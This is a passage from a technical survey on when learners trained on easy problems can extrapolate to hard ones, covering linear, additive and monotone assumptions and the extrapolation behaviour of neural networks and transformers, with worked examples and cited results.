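Suppose the answer to a problem is a weighted sum of its features plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. We need to replace disagreement by mean squared difference, but the condition is the same. The learner estimates the weights by least squares from $n$ easy problems. Let $\Sigma_P$ and $\Sigma_Q$ be the covariance matrices of the features, with all averages equal to zero for simplicity. The estimated weights then have errors whose covariance is about $(\sigma^2/n)\,\Sigma_P^{-1}$, and averaging the squared error of the prediction over hard problems gives

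$$\text{hard error} \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_P^{-1}\Sigma_Q\big).$$

This is the linear case of the Fisher-information bound that Feng and Tian present, so it doesn't require overlap.

Suppose two uncorrelated features both have variance 1 on hard problems, but the second has variance only 0.01 on easy problems. The trace of $\Sigma_P^{-1}\Sigma_Q$ is then $1/1 + 1/0.01 = 101$, compared with 2 if the learner trained on hard problems. With $\sigma = 1$ and 1,000 labels, the error on hard problems is 0.101 instead of 0.002, about what 20 hard labels would give. Hanneke and Kpotufe bound the weak modulus for linear rules by the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_P^{-1}\Sigma_Q$ times $\varepsilon$, which here is $100\,\varepsilon$. The multiplier is large but finite, so more easy data can make up for it.

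Now suppose the second feature has variance 0 on easy problems. If the true rule is $2x_1 + 3x_2$, the easy labels are just $2x_1$ plus noise, and the rule $2x_1 - 3x_2$ fits them equally well. The second weight is therefore undetermined, $\Sigma_P$ has no inverse, and the modulus is infinite. Many fitting procedures choose the smallest weights that fit, so they would set the second weight to 0 and have a mean squared error of 9 on hard problems.

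Addition illustrates both cases. If a linear learner receives the two numbers as two features, training on sums of five-digit numbers determines both weights, and the learner adds six-digit numbers correctly up to the estimation error. The trace is about 200 instead of 2, because six-digit numbers are about ten times as large and the error is squared. If the learner instead receives each digit as a separate feature, the sixth digit is 0 in every training problem, so training doesn't determine its weight, which should be 100,000.

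Features that always vary together cause the same problem. Suppose that every easy problem has as many reasoning steps as sentences. The data then determine only the sum of the two features' weights. If that sum is 5, the prediction for a hard problem with two sentences and eight steps could be 10, 40 or any other number, depending on how the learner divides the sum between the two features.

A learner can detect missing variation in advance, because both covariance matrices depend only on the questions. Curvature is harder to detect. Suppose the easy problems are uniform on $[0,1]$ and the true answer is $x + 0.1x^2$. The best straight line is off by 0.0075 on a typical easy problem, and a hundred labels with noise of 0.1 would usually fail to reveal the difference. At $x = 10$, where the correct answer is 20, the line is too low by 9. If the linear assumption holds, the learner can extrapolate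 any distance in every direction in which the easy problems vary, but an error in the assumption grows with distance and does not shrink with more data.

### Analytic functions

Analytic functions are a class of smooth curves that includes straight lines. A function is analytic if it equals a convergent power series near every point, as polynomials, exponentials and sines do. By a standard theorem, two analytic functions that agree on any interval, however short, agree everywhere. The exact answers for $x$ between −1 and 1 would therefore determine the answers for all $x$, so $\omega(0) = 0$ for this class even with no overlap.

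The guarantee disappears as soon as the knowledge is inexact. Among polynomials of degree $d$ that stay within $\varepsilon$ of zero between −1 and 1, the one that grows fastest outside is $\varepsilon$ times a Chebyshev polynomial. The difference between two candidate rules can therefore grow by the following factors:

| Degree | At $x = 1.1$ | At $x = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 26 |
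| 5 | 4.6 | 362 |
| 10 | 42 | 262,087 |

Analytic functions include polynomials of every degree, so for any positive $\varepsilon$, two analytic functions can agree to within $\varepsilon$ on the interval and differ by any amount at a given point outside it. The modulus is therefore infinite at every point outside the interval. The sine function and its polynomial approximation in the work of Aguilar and colleagues are an example of such a pair.

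We can restore some stability by assuming that the function doesn't grow too large. For a function of a real number, the assumption must bound its values in a region of the complex plane around the easy range. Suppose the region is an ellipse with foci at −1 and 1 that reaches $x = 3$, and two candidate rules differ by at most 1 inside it. If the rules are within 0.001 of each other on the easy range, a classical inequality limits their difference to 0.006 at $x = 1.1$ and 0.17 at $x = 2$. To halve the limit at $x = 2$, the learner must reduce its easy error by a factor of about 16, which takes about 240 times as many noisy labels. Extrapolation by smoothness therefore works close to the boundary but needs far more labels further out. The growth limit is also an assumption about the hard region, so a good fit on the easy problems is no evidence for it.

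### Additive functions

The assumptions so far concern features that go beyond their easy range. Hard problems can also be hard because they combine familiar features in unfamiliar ways. An additive rule has the form

$$f(x) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots,$$

where each $f_i$ is an arbitrary function of its own feature or group of features. Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, prove that such rules can extrapolate if each feature has nearly the same distribution under $P$ as under $Q$ and the covariance of the features is well-conditioned, meaning roughly that no combination of features is close to constant. The joint distribution may change a great deal. They believe this is the first such result to go beyond both linear models and bounded density ratios, and they point out that even two-layer neural networks have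 no guarantee outside the training support without assumptions on the shift.

The marble problems show how this works. Suppose training includes plain problems with small and large numbers but turned problems with small numbers only. "Ben has 8 marbles and Ann has 3 more" gives 11 for Ann. "Ann has 8 marbles, 3 more than Ben" gives 5 for Ben. The plain problem with 500 marbles gives 503. If the answer is one function of the starting number plus another function of the form, then the answer to the turned problem with 500 marbles must be

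$$503 + 5 - 11 = 497,$$

which is correct. The learner needs to know nothing else about either function.

*Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) gives a general criterion that represents each problem as a row of zeros and ones marking which value each feature takes. The learner can predict a new combination if its row is a weighted sum of training rows, with weights that add up to 1. Here the weights are 1, 1 and −1. For two features, the paper also reports a simpler condition from Dong and Ma. Each feature value is a point in a graph, and a line joins two points if their values occur together in some easy problem. If the graph is connected, the easy data determine the answers for every combination. If small numbers occurred only in plain problems and large numbers only in turned ones, the graph would have two separate parts. The learner could then raise its answers to all plain problems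 with large numbers by any amount, lower its answers to all turned problems with small numbers by the same amount, and still fit the training data.

The assumption covers every combination of values that each occur in training, even if they never occur together. It does not cover a starting number, such as 501, that never occurs in training, because $f_1$ is arbitrary and can take any value for that number.

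The assumption fails when the features interact. If the problems say "3 times as many" instead of "3 more" and start from 12 marbles, the plain answer is 36 and the turned answer is 4. With 600 marbles, the plain answer is 1,800 and the correct turned answer is 200, but an additive learner predicts $1{,}800 + 4 - 36 = 1{,}768$ for the turned problem. A learner that assumes a product instead of a sum gets $1{,}800 \times 4 / 36 = 200$, but on the "3 more" problems it would answer 229 instead of 497. Both learners fit the three training answers exactly.

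Netanyahu and colleagues analyse a broad multiplicative case, in which the answer is a sum of products of numbers computed from the two parts of a problem. They bound the error on the missing combinations by $64\,(M/s)^4$ times the error on the others, where $M$ limits the size of the numbers and $s$, a smallest singular value, measures how well the training combinations cover every direction in which the numbers vary. For $M/s = 2$ the factor is 1,024. The example shows why $s$ matters, because the learner divides by 36, and if that answer were close to zero, a small error in it would ruin the prediction.

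Easy data can help choose between the two assumptions if training includes two numbers, each in both forms. With 12 marbles and "3 more", the plain answer is 15 and the turned answer is 9. The sum rule correctly predicts 9 from the other three answers, while the product rule predicts about 7. This supports the sum rule for numbers up to 12. To apply it at 500, the learner must assume that it still holds there.

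### Monotone functions and noise in the input

A rule is monotone if its answer never falls as $x$ rises. For yes-or-no answers in one dimension, the monotone rules are thresholds, which answer no below some cutoff and yes above it. For numerical answers, monotonicity alone gives only a lower limit at larger $x$. For example, if the answer at $x = 2$ is 4, the answer at $x = 2.4$ is at least 4 but could be arbitrarily large.

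Shen and Meinshausen's *Engression* combines monotonicity with an assumption about noise. Most regression models add noise to the function's output, as in $y = g(x) + \eta$. Engression adds it to the input, as in $y = g(x + \eta)$, which pushes some training problems past the edge of the training range.

Suppose easy problems are uniform on $[1,2]$ and the answer at $x$ is $g(x + \text{noise})$, where $g(u) = u^2$ and the noise is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. The 90th percentile of the noise is 0.4. Since $g$ is increasing, the 90th percentile of the answers at $x$ is $g(x + 0.4)$, which is also the median answer at $x + 0.4$. The learner can find this shift of 0.4 within the training range, where the 90th percentile at 1.6 and the median at 2 are both 4. The 90th percentile at $x = 2$ is 5.76, so the learner can conclude that the median answer at 2.4 is also 5.76. The same method works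 up to $x = 2.5$, but no further.

If the noise comes after the function, the 90th percentile at $x = 2$ is 4.4, which reflects only the noise and gives no information about the function beyond $x = 2$. Monotonicity also matters, because if $g$ rose and fell, high answers could come from noise in either direction and the percentiles would no longer match.

The learner must fit the whole distribution of answers for this to work, since squared error rewards only a correct mean. Engression therefore draws two independent predictions $T$ and $T'$ for the same problem and minimises

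$$\mathbb{E}\,|y - T| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|T - T'|.$$

The first term pulls predictions toward the observed answer, and the second keeps them from collapsing to a single value. The loss is smallest when the predictions have the same distribution as the answers.

The method can reach only as far beyond the range as the noise extends. If the noise follows a bell curve, that distance is unlimited in principle, but in practice the sample must contain the rare large values. With a standard deviation of 0.2 and a thousand labels at the edge of the range, the largest noise value falls about 0.65 beyond the edge. Problems with exact answers, such as whether a number is prime, have no noise, so the method cannot reach beyond the range at all.

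It can also go wrong when answers vary because labellers make mistakes, since the high percentiles then reflect those mistakes and a prediction based on them extrapolates the errors. The learner can check whether the shift that links one percentile to another is the same throughout the easy range, but it has to assume that the shift stays the same outside that range. Pathak, Roy and Chakraborty (2026), in *ANGLE*, extend engression to answers that are angles, such as wind directions, and likewise find that smooth functions are enough for ordinary prediction but that extrapolation requires stronger assumptions.

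### Interactions from problems that vary one thing at a time

Additive rules exclude interactions, and the product rule assumes one particular kind. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, ask whether a learner can find an unknown interaction from training data in which only one feature at a time differs from zero. This resembles a difficulty shift in which each easy problem tests a single skill and hard problems test several together. Their model is

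$$y = \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_k g_k\big(\beta_k \cdot x + h_k(\epsilon)\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a single draw from a bell curve, the $f_j$ are separate effects, and each $g_k$ is a curve applied to a weighted sum of features plus noise. As in engression, the noise acts inside the curve.

Suppose the median answer is 1 at baseline, 2 with the first feature switched on, and 3 with the second switched on. If the effects add, the median with both on is 4. If they multiply, it is 6. The three medians fit both cases, but the spread of the answers can help distinguish them. In the multiplicative model $y = e^{\beta \cdot x + h(\epsilon)}$, the spread grows in proportion to the median, whereas in an additive model with noise added outside the curve, the spread is constant. The learner infers the curve from how noise passes through it, then applies the curve to combinations of features it has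 never seen.

Šola and colleagues prove that the data then determine the full distribution of answers for every combination of values that each occur in training, even if they never occur together. Because the noise is unbounded, the data also determine the interaction part beyond the training ranges, up to a constant. The assumptions are demanding. The sum of the interaction terms must increase with $\epsilon$, all the functions must be analytic, and no $g_k$ may be a polynomial. Each interaction must involve a different set of features, and the effect of the noise must grow at different rates in different interactions. If its effects are proportional across all interactions, two models with different interacting features can produce identical training data.

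Their experiments had mixed results. They trained on single drugs and predicted the survival of cancer cells under pairs of drugs, with survival values scaled to variance 1 in the training data. On one dataset, with 11,856 single-drug measurements and 358,560 measurements of pairs, their method had a mean squared error of 1.05, against 1.68 for an additive neural model and 2.52 for an ordinary network. On a second dataset, with 1.4 million single-drug measurements, the additive model did better, with an error of 0.73 against 0.82 for their method. Their networks do not enforce all the theorem's conditions, so the experiments test the general approach more than the theorem itself. They usually set the number of interactions to one, and they observe that single-feature data are a poor guide to whether that choice matters.

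When the model does not satisfy such conditions, exact knowledge of the training cases may not be enough. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) studies how cells respond to treatments, using models in which each treatment shifts a set of hidden variables. It shows that the data can identify the shifts of the observed treatments, up to rotation, without any assumption about how a shift depends on the dose. Predicting an unseen treatment, however, requires the shifts to be linear in the treatment and the new treatment to be a combination of observed ones. In *Concept Modulation Models*, Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive a general criterion for models with hidden variables. Two models that agree on all observed conditions also agree on a new one exactly when certain identities between their density ratios, which hold for the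 observed conditions, also hold for the new one. This is the condition on pairs of rules at $\varepsilon = 0$, so it does not describe how errors in the fit affect predictions for the new condition.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Extrapolated Data Generation*, consider learners that must produce something meeting two requirements that never occur together in training, such as a picture of a peacock eating ice cream. If the requirements depend on separate features, the data determine the distribution of valid results. If they share a feature, as these two share the beak, the data generally do not determine it, because it depends on cases that the selection of training data left out. The learner can still construct a valid example if the same value of the shared feature occurs with each requirement separately. The data approximately determine the distribution if the omitted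 cases are rare in the whole population. That assumption is reasonable for peacocks eating ice cream but doubtful for hard problems, which may be common and are left out because people can't label them.

### What the assumptions mean for difficulty

Some of these assumptions are for hard problems with more extreme features, and others are for hard problems that combine features in new ways, so which one applies depends on what makes the problems hard. Easy data can refute any of these assumptions within the easy range, but cannot show that it holds beyond that range.

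| Assumption | What it would mean for difficulty | What easy data can check |
|---|---|---|
| One switch (threshold) | The answer changes at most once as problems get harder | A second switch within the easy range, but not one beyond it |
| Linear rule | Hard problems have more of the features that already vary among easy ones, and each feature keeps its weight | Whether every feature varies separately, and any curvature that exceeds the noise |
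| Analytic rule with limited growth | One smooth formula covers easy and hard problems and stays moderate well past the hardest of them | Smoothness on the easy range, but not the growth limit |
| Additive rule | Hard problems combine familiar parts, and each part contributes the same whatever the others are | Additivity, where all four combinations of two pairs of values occur |
| Monotone rule with noise in the input | Answers rise with difficulty, and chance makes some easy problems behave like slightly harder ones | Whether one shift links the percentiles throughout the easy range |
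| Interaction learned from single features | Each source of difficulty occurs alone among easy problems, and noise passes through the curve that combines them | The fit to single features, but not the combinations themselves |

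## When do neural networks extrapolate beyond their training range?

Linear, additive and monotone rules can extrapolate because their function classes exclude most alternatives. Neural networks exclude very few, because a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range. Networks that fit the easy problems can therefore give almost any set of answers to the hard ones. Gradient descent from random weights reaches some of the functions that fit much more readily than others, and whether a trained network extrapolates depends on which functions it reaches most readily.

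### Straight lines outside the data

The most common building block of neural networks is the ReLU unit. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A network with two such units is

$$h(x) = 0.5\max(0,x) + \max(0,\,x-0.5).$$

The two-unit ReLU network $f(x) = 0.5\max(0, x) + \max(0, x - 0.5)$ approximates $x^2$ on $[0, 1]$. It equals $x^2$ at 0, 0.5 and 1, and is off by at most 0.0625 in between. Above 0.5 both units are active, so the network's output is a straight line with slope 1.5. At $x = 10$ it gives 14.5, while the correct answer is 100.

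Every finite ReLU network eventually becomes linear along any ray from the origin, but this might happen only very far from the training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that it happens quickly for two-layer networks that are infinitely wide, start from suitably scaled random weights and learn by infinitely small steps. Under these conditions training is equivalent to a kernel method, which is much easier to analyse. For every direction $v$ there is a slope $\beta_v$ such that, for every step $s > 0$ and every tolerance $\varepsilon$,

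$$\left|\frac{h((t+s)v) - h(tv)}{s} - \beta_v\right| < \varepsilon$$

once the distance $t$ is of the order of $1/\varepsilon$. The rate is plausible because each unit switches on or off at most once along a ray, usually near the origin. If a unit's weight along the ray and its constant come from the same bell curve, the chance that it switches beyond a distance of 10 is about 3%, and beyond 100 it is 0.3%.

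Real networks are finite and often deeper, so Xu and colleagues also ran experiments with various depths, widths and learning rates. Straight lines fitted to the networks' predictions outside the training range explained more than 99% of the variation. As the theorem suggests, the networks failed to extrapolate sums of squares, cosines and square roots. With suitable settings they did extrapolate the sum of the features' absolute values, which bends at zero but is linear along every ray.

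When the true rule is linear, a ReLU network can extrapolate correctly, but it is not guaranteed to. Suppose the correct answer is $2x$ and all the easy problems are positive. A linear learner can find the rule from two examples, but a ReLU network can represent both $2x$ and $2|x|$, which agree on every positive number, so the easy problems do not determine its answers to negative ones. Xu and colleagues proved that an infinitely wide ReLU network converges to the true linear rule everywhere if the training support contains a connected region that meets every ray from the origin, such as a box around the origin. For $d$ features, $2d$ carefully chosen examples are enough, with one along each of $d$ perpendicular directions and one along each opposite direction.

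This condition is stricter than the one for linear rules, where the features only had to vary separately. If the inputs are two five-digit numbers, every training point lies in the quadrant where both are positive. The theorem then gives no guarantee for adding six-digit numbers, although the same data determined both weights of a linear learner. In the experiments, errors outside the training range were much larger when some features were only positive or only negative, or one feature was constant.

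How a network extrapolates also depends on its activation function. Xu and colleagues found that networks of tanh units, which level off at −1 and 1, could extrapolate a tanh function if the training range was wide enough, but not other functions. Two-layer networks whose units square their inputs extrapolated quadratic rules, but four-layer networks of the same units didn't, because repeated squaring produces higher powers.

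### Leaving the network a linear step to learn

A network that extrapolates only linear functions can still solve a nonlinear problem if its design already contains the nonlinear part. Finding the shortest route through a road map is an example. The Bellman–Ford algorithm computes the length $d_k(u)$ of the shortest route to a place $u$ that uses at most $k$ roads:

$$d_k(u) = \min_{v}\big[\,d_{k-1}(v) + w(v,u)\,\big],$$

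where $v$ runs over the neighbours of $u$ and $w(v,u)$ is the length of the road between them. If one neighbour is at distance 4 by a road of length 5, and another is at distance 7 by a road of length 1, the shortest route has length $\min(9, 8) = 8$.

A graph neural network similarly stores some numbers for each place and updates them in rounds. In each round a small ReLU network, the module, computes a message from each neighbour, and the usual design sums the messages. With a minimum instead of a sum, the module only has to learn $d + w$, which is linear.

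With a sum, the module has to encode distances so that it can recover the smallest one from the total. For example, it could turn a distance $d$ into $10^{-d}$. The total for the distances 9 and 8 is then $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$, and its negative base-10 logarithm is 7.96, close to the correct 8. But powers and logarithms are curved, and a network that has learned them for short distances will continue them as straight lines for long ones.

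Xu and colleagues call this match between a network's modules and the linear steps of an algorithm "linear algorithmic alignment", and hypothesise that it makes extrapolation possible. In their experiments, networks that take a minimum did well at predicting shortest paths on graphs with unseen sizes, structures and road lengths, but networks that add did not. The design mattered much less inside the training range, so a test on easy problems would be a poor guide to which design extrapolates.

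They proved the hypothesis only for a simpler task, finding the largest number of neighbours that any node in a graph has. Infinitely wide one-layer networks that take a maximum learn this rule if all nodes have the same features and the training graphs are varied enough. Training on rings alone is not enough, because every node in a ring has two neighbours, so the answer is always 2. The result for shortest paths is experimental. The training graphs mattered there too, and the errors were largest when they had very few or very many connections.

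Building a minimum operation into a network requires knowing that the answer involves a minimum. The same shortest-path algorithm works on a map of ten towns or ten thousand, so the designer can be sure the minimum is needed. For problems that nobody can solve reliably, a designer may have to guess which steps the solution needs.

### Features that turn extrapolation into interpolation

Designers can also put the nonlinear part into the inputs. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers of tanh units on noiseless values of the sine function between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, and tested it between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. They trained an identical network on $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ instead of $x$. They made the same comparison with TabPFN, a network pretrained by other researchers to make predictions from tables, without changing its weights. Errors are the average absolute error divided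 by the average absolute value of the correct answer, so a learner that always answers 0 has an error of 100%.

| Learner | Input | Error in the training range | Error outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained from scratch | $x$ | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| Same network | $\sin x$, $\cos x$ | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | $x$ | 0.2% | 226.2% |
| TabPFN | $\sin x$, $\cos x$ | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The features work because they map each number to a point on a circle. The number 4 lies outside the training range, but it maps to the same point, (−0.76, −0.65), as $4 - 2\pi \approx -2.28$, which lies inside. The easy and hard numbers are spread evenly over two disjoint intervals, but each interval covers the circle evenly. The density ratio is therefore infinite when problems are represented by $x$, and exactly 1 when they are represented by points on the circle. The network has to interpolate between familiar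 points, which networks do well.

Like an aligned representation, this overlap helps only if numbers that map to the same point have the same answer. That is true of the sine, but not of the ninth-degree polynomial that nearly matches it on the training range. If the polynomial were the true rule, the network with the sine and cosine features would be off by 99.8%. As in the two-candidate problem, the easy data barely distinguish the two rules, so the person who chooses the features is choosing between them.

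Pretraining can also affect how a network extrapolates. TimesFM, a network pretrained to forecast time series, continued a sine wave with an error of 8.9% from the raw values alone. When Aguilar and colleagues gave it values of a polynomial instead, it still forecast something close to a sine wave, and its error was 99.8%. Its training had apparently biased it toward repeating patterns, which helps when the data do repeat.

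The same paper tests sequence models, including the transformer. The label at position $t$ depends only on $t \bmod P$, where $P$ is the period, and a random table assigns each remainder one of 256 possible labels. The tokens are random and carry no information about the labels, so the model must rely on its position encoding. The researchers trained on the first four periods and tested on the next two, for periods of 64, 256 and 512.

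The transformer's test error was at most 0.2% with an encoding that places each position on a circle of the right period. With the standard sinusoidal encoding it was 98% to 99%, close to the 99.6% from guessing, although both versions had almost no error on the training positions. Mamba and S4D gave the same results. When the model could learn the period, training did not reliably find the right one, even though some setting of the weights would have been correct.

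In a less artificial test, Aguilar and colleagues trained a small transformer on yeast to distinguish DNA that codes for proteins from DNA that doesn't, then tested it on five other organisms. With a standard learned position encoding, its AUROC ranged from 0.46 to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. With features based on the genetic code, which biologists already knew these organisms largely share, it ranged from 0.75 to 0.96.

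### Correct features are not enough

Sine and cosine features map every hard input to values like those seen in training. Other correct features don't, so a flexible network that uses them can still fail on hard inputs. Aguilar and colleagues compared a least-squares linear fit with a neural network on three tasks where the true rule is linear in the right features.

| Task | Linear fit, right features | Network, right features | Network, raw inputs |
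|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2$, trained on 1 to 2 and tested on 2 to 10 | 3.2% | 83.3% | 85.1% |
| Orbital periods of planets, tested on wider orbits | 3.8% | 60.9% | 79.0% |
| Rates of a chemical reaction, tested on other concentrations | 0.0% | 16.9% | 24.4% |

In the first task the right features are logarithms, because $\log x^2 = 2\log x$. The logarithms of the training inputs run from 0 to 0.69 and those of the test inputs from 0.69 to 2.30, so the hard problems are outside the training range even after taking logarithms. The linear fit continues the line beyond that range, but a network can fit the same line on the training range and then bend away from it, as a tanh network does when its units level off.

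This also happens with planet data, not only with artificial functions. By Kepler's third law, the logarithm of a planet's orbital period is 1.5 times the logarithm of its distance from the star, minus half the logarithm of the star's mass, plus a constant. A linear fit to 1,881 planets within half the Earth–Sun distance of their star recovered the two coefficients as 1.493 and −0.493. It then predicted the periods of 481 planets further from their stars with an average error of 3.8%. The network given the same logarithms was almost as accurate on the training planets, with an error of 4.4% against 4.2% for the linear fit.

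The paper also examines a benchmark where the answer is a periodic function of $d$ coordinates and the right features are known exactly. Extrapolation needed those features, a network that could express how the coordinates interact, and roughly $4^d$ training examples, which is 256 for four coordinates and about 65,000 for eight.

Slightly wrong features can be hard to detect because they may still fit the training range well. When the researchers made the assumed frequency 10% too low, the typical error outside the range rose from 0.008 to 0.258, compared with 0.554 for no features at all. Yet the error on the training range was 0.004, lower than the 0.008 with the correct features. Giving the right features for only some of four interacting coordinates was worse than giving none, with errors of 0.50 to 0.60 against 0.35. A developer who builds in only the known part of a hard problem's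 structure can therefore do harm.

### A bit that never changes

Many reasoning problems have discrete inputs, for which "linear outside the range" has no clear meaning. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies inputs made of $d$ bits, each +1 or −1. The learner trains on every input in one part of the domain, fits them all, and is tested on the rest.

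Any rule on such inputs can be written as a polynomial in which no bit appears twice in the same term. Its degree is the number of bits in its longest term. Suppose the correct answer is $x_1x_2$ and the second bit is always +1 in training. Then $x_1x_2$ equals $x_1$ on the training inputs, and $x_1$ has a lower degree.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | In training? | Correct answer $x_1x_2$ | Lowest-degree fit $x_1$ |
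|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | no | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | no | +1 | −1 |

A learner that prefers the lowest-degree fit answers every training input correctly but gets every unseen input wrong. The marble problems have this form because turning a problem reverses the operation. Here $x_1$ is the comparing word and $x_2$ is whether the problem is plain or turned. If all the easy problems are plain, the lowest-degree fit depends only on the comparing word.

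Abbe and colleagues proved that some simplified networks have this preference. In one of them, the random-feature model, the units have random fixed weights and training changes only how the network combines their outputs. A product of $k$ bits contributes to each unit's output with a typical size of $d^{-k/2}$, so long products are faint and the network needs large weights to bring them out. Gradient descent from zero finds the fitting solution with the smallest weights. Up to constants, giving the coefficients $c_1$ and $c_2$ to $x_1$ and $x_1x_2$ costs

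$$d\,c_1^2 + d^2c_2^2, \qquad \text{where } c_1 + c_2 = 1 \text{ to fit the training data.}$$

The cost is smallest when $c_2 = 1/(d+1)$. With 15 bits, the network computes about $0.94x_1 + 0.06x_1x_2$. On the unseen inputs this gives $0.88x_1$, but the correct answer is $-x_1$. As the number of bits grows, the coefficient of $x_1x_2$ goes to zero.

The theorem assumes that the rule depends on a fixed number of bits, that the number of other bits grows, and that the network uses a suitable type of unit. Abbe and colleagues also proved that two kinds of linear network ignore a frozen bit when their initial weights are small. Their evidence for transformers is only experimental. On three test functions of 15 bits, a transformer in which every position can attend to every other learned a function close to the lowest-degree fit.

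The preference for lower-degree solutions is weaker in other network designs. Ordinary feedforward networks kept a noticeable share of the higher-degree terms, and large learning rates could increase that share. A transformer also came close to the correct product of four bits, one of them frozen, when the input contained no other bits, but adding a few irrelevant bits brought back the lower-degree answer.

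Most language models use causal attention, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. With causal attention and no position encoding, the result depended on the positions of the relevant bits. In six of eight placements among 16 bits, the share of the product was at most 0.15. In one of the other two it was 0.55, which gives $-0.10x_1$ on the unseen inputs, with the right sign but a tenth of the right size. Adding position encodings reduced the largest share to 0.17.

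### Inputs with more than two values

The preference for low degree can disappear when inputs take a third value. Suppose again that the correct answer is $x_1x_2$, but now at least one of the two inputs equals 1 in every training problem. The lowest-degree fit is then $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, and the transformer of Abbe and colleagues learned this rule when the inputs were bits. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, repeated the experiment with inputs that can be −1, 0 or 1. Their transformer converged to something very close to

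$$\tfrac12\big(x_1^2x_2^2 + x_1x_2 + x_1 + x_2 - x_1^2 - x_2^2\big),$$

which has degree 4. On all nine possible pairs, this polynomial equals the smaller of the two inputs. The table compares the rules on the four pairs that never occur in training.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Correct answer | Lowest-degree fit | Rule the transformer learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
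| −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

"Take the smaller number" is a simple rule, even though the polynomial that expresses it is complicated. Whether a rule counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it, and for a transformer that language is evidently not always polynomials. The outcome also depended on training details. With a learning rate ten times lower, the network had still not settled after six million steps.

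Pushkin and colleagues found the same limits in theory. They proved that random-feature models with extremely small fixed weights learn a fit of the lowest possible degree for any real-valued inputs, provided that each unit applies a polynomial with no missing terms. With weights of the usual size, this can fail even for a trivial rule. If the correct answer is always 1 and the first input is always 1 in training, one such model learns $0.4x_1 + 0.6$, which gives −0.2 at $x_1 = -2$.

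### Longer inputs

The low-degree preference also helps explain why networks struggle with longer inputs. Abbe and colleagues use the example of parity, the product of all the bits. Multiplying by +1 changes nothing, so the number of −1s can represent the length of the problem.

Suppose the correct rule is the product of three bits, each 1 or −1, and a model trains only on inputs with at most one −1. The rule $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2$ fits all the training inputs, because it gives 1 when there is no −1 and −1 when there is one. With two −1s it gives −3 instead of 1, and with three it gives −5 instead of −1. In general, if the training inputs have at most $r$ −1s, exactly one polynomial of degree $r$ or less fits them. If the correct rule is the product of $k$ bits, the average squared error of that polynomial over all inputs exceeds $\binom{k-1}{r}^2$. For $k = 15$ and $r = 10$ this is about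 a million, while always answering 0 gives an error of 1.

A feedforward network trained on 15 bits showed a milder form of the effect. As Abbe and colleagues narrowed the training inputs from the full range to those with at most ten −1s, and then in steps to those with at most six, the coefficient of the true product shrank and the coefficients of shorter products grew.

The same preference can help a developer who has correct labels at every level of difficulty. Abbe and colleagues trained a network first on inputs with few −1s, then gradually increased the number, so that the network built the long product out of shorter ones. It learned the parity of 30 bits, while ordinary training failed with up to 100,000 examples. The method speeds up learning, but it still requires labels for the inputs with the most −1s.

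*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats a change in problem length as a case of a more general shift, in which a learner trains on problems with few coordinates and is tested on problems with more. An $n$-digit addition, for example, has $n$ coordinates, one for each pair of digits. The paper proves a no-free-lunch theorem for this shift, because the training data contain no information about how the added coordinates affect the answer. An ordinary random-feature model therefore succeeds only if the added coordinates have no effect.

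Changing the model can change whether it extrapolates correctly. Suppose the correct answer is $4x_1 + 3x_2$, and $x_2 = 1$ throughout training. The ordinary model learns $4x_1 + 3$, which is too high by 6 whenever $x_2 = -1$. If the model instead receives only the combination $0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2$, the lowest-degree fit is five times that combination, which is correct everywhere. The combination already contains the ratio of the two weights, which the model could not have learned from the easy data because $x_2$ never varies there.

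For transformers, the corresponding choice is the position encoding. Chen and colleagues analyse a much simplified attention model whose weights depend only on positions. With absolute positions, each pair of positions has its own weight. After training on inputs of up to five tokens, the weight between positions 6 and 8 is still zero, so the model cannot use that pair. With relative positions, the weight depends only on the distance between tokens, so the model can use the weight it learned for positions 3 and 5 on positions 6 and 8. This works only for distances that occurred in training.

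Addition written as text breaks this pattern. Suppose both numbers and the answer are written last digit first, after a start marker. Each digit of the answer comes 10 places after the matching digit of the first number when the numbers have four digits, and 12 places after it when they have five, even though the arithmetic is the same. Matching digits are still equally far from the marker before them, which is the start marker for the first number, the plus sign for the second and the equals sign for the answer. Chen and colleagues built an encoding, RPE-Square, that compares these distances.

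The researchers then trained full transformers to copy strings of one to five tokens. A transformer with ordinary relative positions failed on strings of six to ten tokens, but one with RPE-Square succeeded. After training on four-digit addition, only the transformer with RPE-Square could add five-digit numbers, and with longer training it did so almost perfectly. The addition problems in the test were only one digit longer than those in training, and in both tasks the researchers knew how the longer problems work before they designed the encoding.

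Chen and colleagues also discuss transformers that handle longer inputs without any special design, after training on a very small share of long examples. They argue that this doesn't contradict their theorem, because a few long examples are very different from none. A model that has seen only three-digit sums can ignore everything after the third digit and still fit its data perfectly. A handful of correctly labelled five-digit sums is enough to rule out such a model.

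## Can a learner tell which hard problems its training does not cover?

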